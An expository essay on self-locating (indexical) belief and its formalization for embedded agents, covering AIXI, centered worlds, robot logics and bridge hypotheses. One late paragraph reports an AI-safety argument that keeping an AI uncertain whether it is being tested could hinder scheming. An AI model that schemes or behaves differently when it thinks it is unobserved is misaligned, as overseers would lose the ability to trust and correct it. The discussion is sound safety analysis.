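# Indexical knowledge and self-location for embedded agents

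## What it means for an agent to be inside the world it models

Self-location is the problem of working out who, where or when one is in a described world, or which of several copies one is. It involves beliefs that people express with words such as "I", "here" and "now". Philosophers call these beliefs indexical, and their truth depends on who holds them, where and when. "It is raining here" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo at the same moment, whereas the truth of "it rains more in Bergen than in Cairo" does not depend on who believes it, where or when. The difference matters for specifying mathematically an agent that learns about and acts in a world it is part of, because such an agent can have an accurate description of everything that exists and still not know which part of the description refers to itself.

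A trail map illustrates the problem of self-location. If someone scrapes off the "you are here" arrow, the map is still as accurate about the valley as before, but a lost hiker can no longer use it directly. He may be able to find his position by matching the map to what he sees, such as a lake on his left and a chapel ahead, if only one spot on the map has both. If two spots fit equally well, he can't determine which one he is at just by getting a more detailed map. He needs another observation or, failing that, a rule for dividing his confidence between them.

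Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, describes a case in which prisoners know the makeup of their world but have no evidence about which place in it is theirs. The world consists of a dungeon of one hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. Every prisoner knows this and has to guess the colour of his own cell. Bostrom's answer is blue, with 90 percent probability, and he reports that most people he has talked to agree. The prisoners need not have been assigned to cells at random. They may have been there since the beginning of the universe, and the answer is the same as long as they know nothing that links their history to a colour. The 90 percent is therefore a prisoner's degree of confidence about his own location, not the probability of some chance event in the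 dungeon. It depends on a rule for turning the proportion of prisoners in blue cells into confidence, and a survey of the dungeon would not reveal that rule.

### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Most formal theories of rational action don't address what it means for an agent to be inside the world, because they model the agent as separate from its environment. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and it interacts with its environment only through fixed input and output channels. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and the physical processes of that world carry out its computations.

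*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems, illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and changes only through the controller. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no such function because her choice is itself part of the environment, and she is too small to store an exact model of it.

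Demski and Garrabrant describe agents like Emmy as lacking well-defined input and output channels, being smaller than their environment, being able to reason about and improve themselves, and being made of parts similar to the rest of the world. They warn that these features are entangled, and one of the entanglements raises the problem of self-location. An environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it. Once there is a copy, pointing at a wire no longer identifies "the agent's inputs", because there are two wires. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because he is in front of the screen whatever the game contains.

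A second weakness of a map drawn from inside the world is that the map is part of the world it depicts. *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey, gives the example of a road under construction. Someone tries to map the road's final route, but the builders see the map and build a different route to prove it wrong, so no map they see can be correct. A missing "you are here" mark is a different problem, because a map can lack one and still be right in every detail.

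### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The most exact theory of a learning agent is Cartesian, and much of the work on embedded agents borrows parts of it. Ray Solomonoff proposed its core in 1964. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) presents the problem as a prediction game. The environment is a Turing machine, an idealized computer, with an output tape that only moves forward. Each turn, the agent states its probability that the next bit will be 1, and then the machine writes that bit. The agent's score for the turn is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that was written.

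A good predictor needs a starting opinion about which machine it faces. Solomonoff's choice favours simple machines. Fix a universal Turing machine $U$, one that can run the program of any other machine, and give each program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$. This weighting is the universal prior. Demski and Garrabrant offer a picture of where the number comes from: feed $U$ with coin flips instead of a written program, and the chance that the flips spell out a given program of $n$ bits is $2^{-n}$. The weight of a string of data $x$ is then the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with $x$:

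$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Some programs stop writing at some point, so the weights of the possible continuations can add up to less than the weight of $x$. For this reason Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat $\xi$ as a "semimeasure" and not as a proper probability measure.

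Solomonoff induction is Bayesian updating on this prior. The agent discards every program that disagrees with the data so far and predicts using the weights of the remaining programs. Suppose only three programs remain after the data 111. One has 10 bits and writes 1s forever, one has 12 bits and writes four 1s followed by 0s, and one has 13 bits and writes three 1s followed by 0s. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, because each extra bit halves the weight. The first two programs predict another 1, so the agent gives it a probability of 10/11. If the next bit is 1, the agent discards the 13-bit program and assigns 80 percent probability to the 10-bit program and 20 percent to the 12-bit program.

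The mixture gives a given $n$-bit program weight $2^{-n}$, so the probability it assigns to any data is at least $2^{-n}$ times the probability that the program assigns. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds the program's by at most $n$ bits, however long the agent runs. Program lengths depend on the choice of $U$, which the theory does not specify.

A hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a program that writes the agent's data to a tape, bit by bit. The program may simulate a whole galaxy, but it must output exactly the bits that this agent receives, so it needs some instruction that selects them from everything else in the simulation. The formalism doesn't separate the instructions that select the bits from those that simulate the physics, so an agent could become an excellent predictor without ever holding a separate belief about where in the galaxy it is.

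Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) adds actions to this scheme. In each cycle $k$ the agent sends out an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, up to a final cycle $m$. It picks its action by the formula

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \ldots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \ldots + r_m\right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

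which is easiest to read from the right. The last sum collects the weight of all environment programs $q$ that would answer these actions with exactly these observations and rewards. The bracket multiplies that weight by the total reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over the possible replies of the environment and choose the best action at every later step, and AIXI carries out the first action of the resulting plan.

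Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI, which Hutter invented, a "Cartesian dualist". Its policy is fixed and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it, so it is like a person playing a video game. AIXI also could not discover that it was part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI.

Making the agent computable does not solve this problem. Soares considers an inductor restricted to programs that are shorter than some length and run for at most $t$ steps between turns. To run them all, the inductor must itself take more than $t$ steps per turn, and so must any world that contains it. The inductor excludes all such worlds, so it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

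In Soares's "Heating Up game", an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize with a simple action, for a reward of 1, or crack the box and take all ten, for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes a great deal of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, leaving a reward of 0. No environment program in Hutter's framework can represent this game, because the environment receives only the agent's action, which doesn't show how hot the processor became while computing it. Scoring an agent in this game requires first locating it in the world as a piece of hardware with a temperature.

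### The problem of naturalized induction

Soares uses "naturalized induction" to name the prediction problem faced by an agent that is part of its environment and computed by it. Solomonoff's version of the problem is fully specified by a set of environments, a score, and a distribution over the environments. Soares finds that the naturalized version lacks all three. The set should presumably include only environments that contain the agent's algorithm, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a Turing machine to "embed" an algorithm, and it is unclear which set of mathematical structures would be sure to include the real world. The score is unclear because the world can alter the agent's internals, and because the agent might build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. The distribution should favour simplicity, but the simplicity of "possible realities" is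 harder to define than program length. Soares expects a good formalization to clarify how the fact that a reasoner exists should affect its beliefs. In the same paper, he asks how to locate an agent within an environment that embeds it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the difficulty as a mismatch of types (a phrase they credit to Caspar Oesterheld) between the agent's data, which are "mental stuff", and its models, which are made of "physics stuff". AIXI's environment has a slot for the agent, and this slot connects the data to the model. Without it, the agent may need a bridge hypothesis, an uncertain and revisable rule that links states of the modeled world to the agent's own data. Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that this is the right structure, because each hypothesis then depicts a world as if seen from outside, a "view from nowhere" in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, which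 they say is perhaps a strange thing to do.

They take the idea of a bridge from Rob Bensinger, who set it out in a series of online essays in 2013. A reader of one essay asked whether the agent's location in a world is part of the bridge hypothesis or a given. Bensinger replied that he would come to this later, and that indexical knowledge, including anthropics, did not yet seem to be a solved problem. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed anthropic reasoning, which they describe as reasoning about how many copies of oneself exist, as an open problem of embedded world-models, separate from naturalized induction.

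Since then the theory of AIXI has moved closer to embedded agents. The most direct change is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including actions, so that the programs in the prior must predict the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analyse this variant, "joint AIXI", in a world where every percept repeats the preceding action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability it gives to the correct sequence of percepts tends to zero. An adversary has to pick those action sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce one itself. If the prior is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, the agent learns every deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. How joint AIXI would behave under its own policy remains open.

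Wyeth and Hutter view an older design from MIRI more favorably. It gives both the agent and its hypothetical environments access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about machines that can themselves query the oracle, and randomizes where a definite answer would create a paradox. An agent with this oracle can fall within its own hypothesis class, though it still needs unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same device. Its hypotheses are "universes" that include the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions together with its percepts, so its actions become evidence about other agents that run similar programs.

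These designs remove much of the Cartesian boundary between agent and environment, but they leave the self-location question largely unresolved because the agent still receives a single history of actions and percepts labelled as its own. If a universe contains two machines with identical histories, a probability distribution over such histories cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about which machine it is.

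Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2012) described an agent that is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Soares objects that their description of the problem requires a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment. Demski and Garrabrant object that it is written from the standpoint of a designer who looks at reality from outside, which an embedded agent cannot do.

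### The incubator

A case from Bostrom's chapter shows what remains. In an otherwise empty world, a machine called the incubator tosses a fair coin. If the coin falls tails, the machine makes one room containing a black-bearded man. If it falls heads, the machine makes two rooms, one containing a black-bearded man and the other a white-bearded man. The machine is mindless and does not count as an observer. The rooms are dark, so nobody knows the colour of his own beard, and everyone the machine creates learns all of these facts. You find yourself in one of the rooms. How confident should you be that the coin fell tails? The lights then go on and you see that your beard is black. How confident should you be now?

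Unlike in the dungeon case, the number of observers here depends on the coin, and this difference causes most of the later disagreement. There are two possible worlds and three possible positions, since the heads world contains two men. A white beard would have proved heads. A black beard fits both outcomes, and people disagree about whether it should change anyone's mind about the coin. They also disagree about the right answer in the dark. The two best-known rules for such cases, the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption, give different probabilities both in the dark and after the beard is seen.

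The case also applies to a Solomonoff-style agent if the first bit of its data is 0 for a black beard and 1 for a white one. A complete simulation of the heads world predicts with certainty a 0 in one room and a 1 in the other, but by itself it gives no probability that the agent's own bit will be 0.

A formal agent in one of these rooms has six tasks. It has to represent its situation in a notation that distinguishes "heads, and I have the black beard" from "heads, and I have the white beard", although the world is the same in both. It needs a rule that links physical events, such as light reflected off a beard, to the datum "black". It must weigh the three positions before the lights go on, and update the weights when they do and as time passes. If its model of the world consists of particles or of bits on a tape, without labels such as "man" and "room", it has to find itself in the model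 by recognizing the process that carries out its own reasoning. Finally, it has to act. Suppose a bookmaker offers each man in each room the same bet on the coin. In the heads world, two men reason in the same way from the same information, so whatever one decides in the dark, the other presumably decides too.

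## How a belief about one's own location can be written down

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, gives the best-known evidence that a third-person description leaves something out. He recalls following a trail of spilled sugar up one supermarket aisle and down the next, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually he realized that the sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

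Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, so that belief doesn't explain why he stopped. Replacing the description with his name doesn't explain it either. "John Perry is making a mess" would make him look in his cart only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Nor is it enough for the belief to be about the right man. In a variant of the story, Perry sees his own reflection in a mirror and takes it for another shopper. He points and says, truly, "he is making a mess", and speeds up to catch him. Beliefs about time raise the same problem. A professor knows that a meeting starts at noon, and at noon he is still sitting in his office. He gets up when he comes to believe that it starts now.

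A case from David Lewis blocks the reply that the shopper merely lacked some ordinary fact about the man with the sack. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who know exactly which possible world they live in, and therefore every impersonal fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because they see every part of their world equally well and can't tell which viewpoint is theirs. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, even though he already knew every impersonal fact.

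Intuitions about such gods may be weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) notes that cases of pure ignorance have to be strange, because anyone who knows a description that fits only himself can locate himself with ordinary facts. Cases in which people agree about the facts but act differently are more common. For example, two hikers, John and David, agree that a bear is attacking John and not David, but John curls up into a ball and David runs for help.

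Some philosophers still reject the conclusion. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), call the entire topic an illusion, whereas Perry, in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), maintains that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he had in mind. An agent's designer can leave part of this dispute open. Two robots that store the same description of a room must move differently to reach the same door from different places, so something in each robot has to account for the difference. It could be part of what the robot believes, part of how it holds the belief, or part of the machinery outside its beliefs that turns them into movement.

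### Centered worlds

For Lewis, the difference lies in what the agent believes. He abandoned the view that the object of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true, and replaced that set with a property the believer ascribes to himself. A god who discovered that he was the one with the manna would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain, which he has and the other god lacks. Ordinary beliefs work the same way. Someone who believes that a glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does.

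Sets of centered worlds can be used in place of properties. A centered world is a possible world with a marked individual and time, often written as a triple $\langle w, t, i\rangle$. Lewis found the idea in W. V. Quine, who had used it for a cat running from a dog. The cat wants to be on a roof and fears the dog's jaws, but some possible worlds contain one cat like him on a roof and another like him in a dog's jaws. He wants such a world if the marked individual is the cat on the roof, and fears it if the marked individual is the cat in the dog's jaws.

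A corridor with a box in it is enough to show the notation at work. The corridor has ten cells, numbered from left to right as the robots in it see them, and all the robots face the same way. The box is at cell 7. In world $w_1$ there is one robot, at cell 8. In world $w_2$ there are two identical robots, at cells 6 and 8. A robot in the corridor knows all of this, but it doesn't know which world is actual or, if there are two robots, which one it is. Nothing moves for now, so the time can stay out of the notation. The robot has three possibilities to consider:

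- $A = \langle w_1, \text{the robot at cell 8}\rangle$
- $B = \langle w_2, \text{the robot at cell 6}\rangle$
- $C = \langle w_2, \text{the robot at cell 8}\rangle$

| | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The box is at cell 7" | true | true | true |
| "There are two robots" | false | true | true |
| "The box is to my left" | true | false | true |

Two worlds give four ordinary propositions, since each world can be in the set or out of it, and three centered worlds give eight sets. The four extra sets are $\{B\}$, $\{C\}$, $\{A, B\}$ and $\{A, C\}$, each of which includes only one of the two positions in $w_2$. "The box is to my left" is $\{A, C\}$. No set of worlds can replace it, because $w_2$ would have to be both in the set and out of it.

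Suppose the robot has a touch sensor on its left side, and the sensor fires. The robot can then discard $B$. It knows that the box is to its left, and since it already knew that the box is at cell 7, it can conclude that it is at cell 8. It still doesn't know whether it is alone. If the sensor doesn't fire, only $B$ remains. The robot then learns that it is at cell 6 and that a second robot exists, so it has used evidence about its own position to work out which world is actual.

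Lewis describes the same kind of inference in a case from Perry. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a detailed account of the library and a biography of himself. Like the hiker with the trail map, he can work out who and where he is only by matching what he reads to what he sees. This works only if exactly one person in his world fits what he sees. He must start with a belief about his own situation, just as the robot needed its sensor.

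Lewis thinks that Bayesian decision theory can stay almost as it was, with probabilities and values attached to centered worlds instead of worlds. How to choose the probabilities is a separate and disputed matter. To show why the switch is needed, he gives the example of Lingens, who has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is at Stanford and should go downstairs to get out, and the other is in Widener Library and should go up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man in each, which makes eight cases. If both men go down, the result is good for Lingens if he is the Stanford amnesiac and bad if he is the other one. Both cases are in the same world, so a list that gives each world one value can't guide his choice.

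The time in the triple matters as soon as anything changes. An insomniac may know that he lies awake for the whole night of 13 to 14 February 1978 and still wonder what time it is. Lewis attributes this ignorance to a momentary stage of the man, such as the stage at 3:49 a.m., rather than to the man as he extends through the night. A machine that stores centered beliefs must constantly update them. If the robot at cell 8 turns around, the belief "the box is to my left" becomes false although the box hasn't moved, and the robot needs a rule for rewriting it.

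Communication also becomes harder. When a speaker passes on an ordinary proposition, the hearer can adopt the same belief. But if the robot at cell 8 in $w_2$ sends "the box is to my left" and the robot at cell 6 copies the sentence into its memory, the second robot believes something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution called recentering, in which the hearer adopts a different but related belief, here "the box is to the left of the robot that sent this". Another proposal, multicentering, marks all the participants, as in $\langle w, t, \langle i_1, i_2\rangle\rangle$ for a sender and a receiver, and each derives its own belief from its place in the list. Either way, the receiver has to know how it is related to the sender before it can use the message.

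### Rivals to centered worlds

Perry had considered a similar device, propositions that are true only for a person at a time, and found that it didn't explain why he stopped his cart. Another shopper or a reader of his article can believe that "I am making a mess" is true for Perry, and neither will look in a cart. It also isn't enough for the believer to be the person for whom the proposition is true, at the time when it is true. Perry imagines that the professor studies indexicals and has written "My meeting starts now" on the board. The professor has believed for hours that this sentence is true for him at noon, and he still believes it when noon comes, but he doesn't get up.

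Lewis's account seems to escape this objection, because ascribing a property to oneself differs from believing that the property belongs to someone. But the set $\{A, C\}$ doesn't record that difference, so a robot that stores the set also needs a convention, built into how it uses its memory, that the marked individual is the robot itself.

Perry distinguishes what a person believes from the state in which he believes it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, so we can expect them all to look in their carts. But they don't believe the same thing, because each belief is about a different person. A belief state works like a function that takes a person and a time and returns an ordinary proposition. A person can also keep believing the same thing as his belief state changes. The professor believes of noon that the meeting begins then, first by thinking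 "it will begin", then "it is beginning", then "it has begun", and he should prepare, move and apologize in turn. Rip Van Winkle wakes after twenty years in the same belief states he fell asleep in, so he has many new false beliefs, such as that he is a young man.

Lewis concedes that Perry's scheme works as well as his own but doubts that its extra complexity is useful. Perry's scheme does seem to explain agreement more directly. Suppose a madman called Heimson thinks he is David Hume and convinces his psychiatrist. The two men agree about something, even though the psychiatrist doesn't think that he himself is Hume. On Perry's scheme, they both believe an ordinary proposition about Heimson. Lewis explains their agreement indirectly, through what each man ascribes to himself and how each is related to Heimson.

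An agent that reasons with probabilities faces a further problem on Perry's account. If the robot at cell 8 in $w_2$ thinks "I am at cell 8", it believes that a certain robot is at cell 8, which it never doubted about $w_2$. It is unsure which robot its own "I" refers to. Probabilities assigned only to what the robot believes would not represent this uncertainty, so they have to be assigned to belief states, or to pairs of a world and an occupant, which are again centered worlds.

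Robert Stalnaker wanted to keep ordinary propositions. Lewis quotes an argument of his from 1976 that sets of worlds are the right objects for a theory of rational action, in which belief ranks the alternative situations by probability and desire ranks them by how good they are. To carry this through, one has to treat ignorance of one's location as ignorance of which world is actual. The two gods then require a second world that matches the first in every quality, except that the gods have traded places. Philosophers who accept such differences between worlds are called haecceitists, and Lewis discusses the move as one that they might make. He grants them the second world and argues that it doesn't help. Let the god on the tallest mountain know that he is in the first world and not in the second. He still has two mountains to choose from in the first. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy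 tentatively groups an account that Stalnaker published in 2008 with Perry's.)

In the corridor, the haecceitist would split $w_2$ into a world with robot X at cell 6 and robot Y at cell 8, and another with X and Y swapped. This approach works well if the designer has told the robot that it is X. The robot then only has to find out where X is, which is an ordinary question about the world. The approach doesn't work for a robot that has no such name or shares its name with a copy.

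In *Précis of The Situated Self*, Ismael (2011) describes how a mind that models itself separates the way the world is from its own situation, which it treats as a "free parameter". The mind locates itself on an internal map much as a red dot locates the reader of a printed map, and it must keep updating the dot as its surroundings and its own position change. Gottlob Frege treated indexicals as convenient abbreviations for complete thoughts that mean the same in every context. Ismael reverses this usual order of dependence, arguing that such thoughts connect to the world only through simpler, context-dependent representations.

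On Ismael's account, a complete mapping relates parts of current experience to their causes in the environment, as well as naming a person, a place and a time. The robot, for instance, has to connect its sensor's signal to contact with a box before it can put the dot anywhere. The triple $\langle w, t, i\rangle$ has no entry for that connection. But Ismael describes how minds work rather than offering a calculus, and her description gives no rule for how a robot should divide its confidence between two places for the dot.

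Some people who work on AI safety have recently made a similar distinction between an AI system's world model and its indexical information. A system might know a great deal about how developers test AI systems and still not know whether it is in a test. They argue that a system needs both kinds of knowledge to scheme competently, so keeping it uncertain about its own situation might guard against scheming while reducing its usefulness less than a poorer world model would. Others reply that a system may need only a rough idea of its location, which ordinary tasks provide. For example, a request to plan publicity for a product contains many clues about where the output will go.

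### Notations for machines

Lespérance and Levesque (1990), in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, built a logic for robots on the informal proposals of Perry and especially Lewis. Every formula is true or false at an index $(w, a, t)$, made up of a world, an agent and a time. The terms *self* and *now* refer to the agent and the time of the index, and "here" becomes Pos(*self*), the position of that agent. A relation $K$ between indices represents knowledge:

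$$\big((w,a,t),(w',a',t')\big) \in K$$

means that, for all that agent $a$ knows at time $t$ in world $w$, the actual world may be $w'$, he may be $a'$ and the time may be $t'$. The formula Know($\varphi$) is true at an index if $\varphi$ is true at every index that $K$ links to it. In the corridor, $K$ links each of $A$, $B$ and $C$ to all three before the robot reads its sensor. Once the sensor has fired, $K$ links $A$ and $C$ only to themselves and each other, and Know("the box is to my left") becomes true at both. Two further operators, By and At, shift the agent and the time, so that the logic can also express what another robot knows or what will be true later.

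The logic defines what an agent is able to do. For a simple action $\delta$ and a goal $\varphi$,

$$\text{Can}(\delta, \varphi) := \exists d\; \text{Know}\big(d = \delta \wedge \text{Res}(d, \varphi)\big)$$

where Res says that the agent can physically perform the action and that the goal must hold afterwards. In other words, the agent knows which action it is and knows that doing it will work. An earlier theory by Robert Moore required the agent to know who it is in an objective way. Lespérance and Levesque argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient. A robot can know that unit 12 would reach the box by extending its arm to the left and not know that it is unit 12. It can also extend its arm to the left without knowing any unit's number.

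Suppose the robot has to stamp the box. Before it reads its sensor, it isn't able, in the defined sense, to do this by reaching left, because that action fails at $B$. But the definition also covers plans. An agent can reach a goal by doing one action and then another if the first is sure to leave it able to reach the goal by the second. For a plan that branches on a condition, the agent must know whether the condition holds and be able to carry out the branch that applies. The robot is therefore able to stamp the box by reading its sensor and then reaching left if the box is on the left and right if it isn't, and this plan contains no cell number.

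To act on the box, then, the robot needs the belief "the box is to my left" rather than "the box is at cell 7". More generally, Lespérance and Levesque (1995) argue in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* that a robot that knows an object's relative position can usually go and pick it up without knowing its absolute position. The cell number is still useful because it remains correct when the robot turns around, another robot can copy it without translation, and the robot can use it to find a box that is out of sight. But to use the cell number for any movement, the robot has to combine it with a belief about its own cell and heading.

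Deictic representation omits even the cell number. It picks out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing, without recording which object it is. Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* describes a program that displays complex, apparently planned behaviour without explicit models of the world. *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes, contrasts an entry such as "(at block-213 427 991)" with "the-block-I'm-pushing". With the second kind of entry, the program does not have to try its rules on every block in turn. In the corridor, the robot would hold the same entry, "the-box-on-my-left", at $A$ and at $C$, and would stamp the box in either place. But it could not record that a second robot may exist, or that the box it is touching now is the one it stamped yesterday.

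A related proposal removes indexicals from the agent's stored sentences. *Now*, a paper on acting agents, accepts that rational action requires indexicality but places it in the interaction between reasoning and acting instead of in the language of representation. A robot designed this way could store impersonal sentences, and the link between its reasoning and its own arm would determine whose arm moves.

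Robotics engineers often treat location as a hidden state variable, a quantity that affects the robot's data but that the robot can't observe directly. The state consists of a world $w$ and the robot's own cell $x$, and the robot revises its probabilities $b$ after each observation $o$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(w, x) \propto P(o \mid w, x)\, b(w, x)$$

Suppose the touch sensor is unreliable and fires with probability 0.9 if the box is on the robot's left and 0.1 if it isn't. Let the starting probabilities be 1/2 for $A$ and 1/4 each for $B$ and $C$, which is one of several defensible choices. If the sensor fires, multiplying each starting probability by the probability of firing in that case gives 0.45, 0.025 and 0.225. Dividing these by their sum of 0.7 gives about 64 percent for $A$, 4 percent for $B$ and 32 percent for $C$. The robot is now 96 percent confident that the box is to its left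 but only 64 percent confident that it is alone.

| Notation | "The box is to my left" | "The box is at cell 7" |
|---|---|---|
| Centered worlds | $\{A, C\}$ | $\{A, B, C\}$ |
| Belief states (Perry) | a state that gives each robot a different proposition | a state that gives every robot the same proposition |
| Indexical logic (Lespérance and Levesque) | Know(Pos(box) = the cell to the left of *self*) | Know(Pos(box) = 7) |
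| Deictic representation | the-box-on-my-left | no equivalent |
| Hidden state variable | box cell = $x - 1$ | box cell = 7 |

The hidden variable looks like an ordinary physical quantity because most such models contain only one robot of interest, and the designer has already decided that $x$ is that robot's position. In $w_2$, a complete physical state lists one robot at cell 6 and another at cell 8, but has no entry for "own cell". The model needs another variable to specify which of the two robots is receiving the data, and measuring the corridor from outside would not reveal its value.

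## Whether the location is given or belongs to the bridge hypothesis

The robot in the corridor could infer its position from a signal because its designer had told it what the signal means. An agent that has to learn about its own construction must guess what its signals mean and revise that guess, which is called its bridge hypothesis. Rob Bensinger explained the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, whose whole world has nine tiles.

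Cai receives data in rows of four colours, each of them cyan (C), magenta (M) or yellow (Y), and has to predict the next row. So far it has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY. Cai assumes that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change shade step by step according to fixed local rules. The grid is three tiles by three. Each tile is white, black or grey, and only the tiles directly above, below, left and right of it can affect it. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle, and it takes the four colours in a row to come from its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order. (To say that Cai "takes" or "believes" something is shorthand for how its program weights predictions.)

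Cai can't make a prediction from any of this until it has a rule that links shades to colours, because its model contains no cyan and its data contain no black. Even if the model's tiles were cyan, magenta and yellow, Cai would still have to assume that a cyan tile produces a cyan datum, which is also a rule.

In Bensinger's Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. The physics is more complicated than this rule. A grey tile and a white tile side by side swap shades, except that a white tile directly between a white tile and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile. If the grid starts with a grey tile east of Cai, a black bottom row and white everywhere else except Cai's own tile, the first row of data is CYYM. The grey then moves to the top right corner, where Cai can't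 see it, and the next row is CYYY. The grey then moves back to the tile east of Cai while the northern tile, which is between white and grey, turns black, giving CYCM. Then the northern tile turns white again and the grey returns to the corner, giving CYYY. The cycle repeats, so the next row should be CYCM.

Under hypothesis B, the only physical law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. No tile ever turns black, so B needs another explanation for the cyan in the third place of the third row. Under B, the northern tile was grey at that moment, and the bridge has an exception that makes a grey tile look cyan if it is to the north, although grey tiles elsewhere look magenta. B therefore has simpler physics than A but a more complex bridge. Bensinger presents both as fitting the data so far. Their predictions about later rows differ, but without more information Cai may be unable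 to rule out either.

### Nine tiles and six colour codes

Both hypotheses assume that Cai is in the middle of the grid, an assumption that doesn't come from the data. If Cai drops it, Cai could be any of nine tiles. There are also six ways to pair three colours with three shades, so each description of the grid has 9 × 6 = 54 possible links to the data. If Cai treats all 54 as equally likely, identifying one takes $\log_2 54$, or about 5.8 bits of information, with 3.2 for the tile and 2.6 for the colour code.

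That sum treats the tile and the code as separate questions, but they are connected if the edges of the grid are walls. A corner tile then has two neighbours, a tile halfway along a side has three, and only the middle tile has four. Once Cai reads the four patches of colour as four neighbouring tiles, it has to be in the middle, and only 6 of the 54 links remain. Cai has inferred its position from a decision about what the patches mean, rather than observed it.

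Cai might instead be in the bottom left corner. In all four rows of data, the first patch is cyan and the second is yellow, which is what Cai would see there if a wall to the south always looked cyan and a wall to the west always looked yellow. Only the last two patches would then show tiles. This code is more complicated, because the two walls need different colours. But with suitable laws for the other tiles, it fits the data as well as the hypothesis that the tile to the south is always black and the tile to the west is always white. If the first patch ever turned magenta, Cai would have to give up both this code and this corner.

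If the edges wrap around instead, so that a step off the right side leads back to the left, every tile has four neighbours and all nine positions remain possible. But shifting Cai and the whole pattern by one column doesn't change the data, so what Cai sees can depend only on its position relative to the other shades.

Engineers face the same ambiguity when they calibrate a robot. A camera mounted ten degrees too far to the left sends the same picture as a correctly mounted camera on a robot that has turned ten degrees to the left. The robot can tell the two apart by driving forward, because it moves in the direction its body faces, not the direction its camera points. Cai is a tile that can't move, so it can't run this test.

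The designer therefore has to decide where in the agent the location goes, and whether evidence can change it.

| Where the location is kept | What can change it |
|---|---|
| In the agent's fixed wiring or code | only the designer |
| In the bridge hypothesis | any datum, together with the sensory code |
| In a separate distribution over copies, paired with a physical theory | data that favour one pair over another |
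| In no separate component | changes to the built-in model, or to the data themselves |

### A location that the designer supplies

AIXI and other Cartesian agents don't infer their own location. Whatever arrives on the input channel counts as their data. Bensinger calls this kind of link a bridge axiom, which is a bridge rule that the agent holds with certainty and can't revise.

One argument for bridge axioms is that an agent can't learn anything until it treats some data as its own, so it has to start with some assumption. Another is that the designer may already know the agent's location. The engineer who bolts a robot arm to a factory floor knows its position to the millimetre, and making the arm infer its position would only add error.

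Perspective-based reasoning turns this practical point into a principle. Its proponent compares the first-person perspective to an axiom, a starting point for reasoning that one can use but not analyse further. On this view, "I" has no reference class, and it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that I am this particular person. One also must not switch to another perspective halfway through an argument, just as one must not mix statements derived from different sets of axioms. The proponent notes that this closely resembles a Cartesian agent, and takes the resemblance as a reason not to dismiss Cartesian models.

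However, such questions can affect decisions. On this view, a man in the dark who is told that the incubator's coin fell heads has no probability for having the black beard. But if someone offers him a bet on it, he will accept at some odds and refuse at others, and calling the probability meaningless doesn't help him decide which odds to accept.

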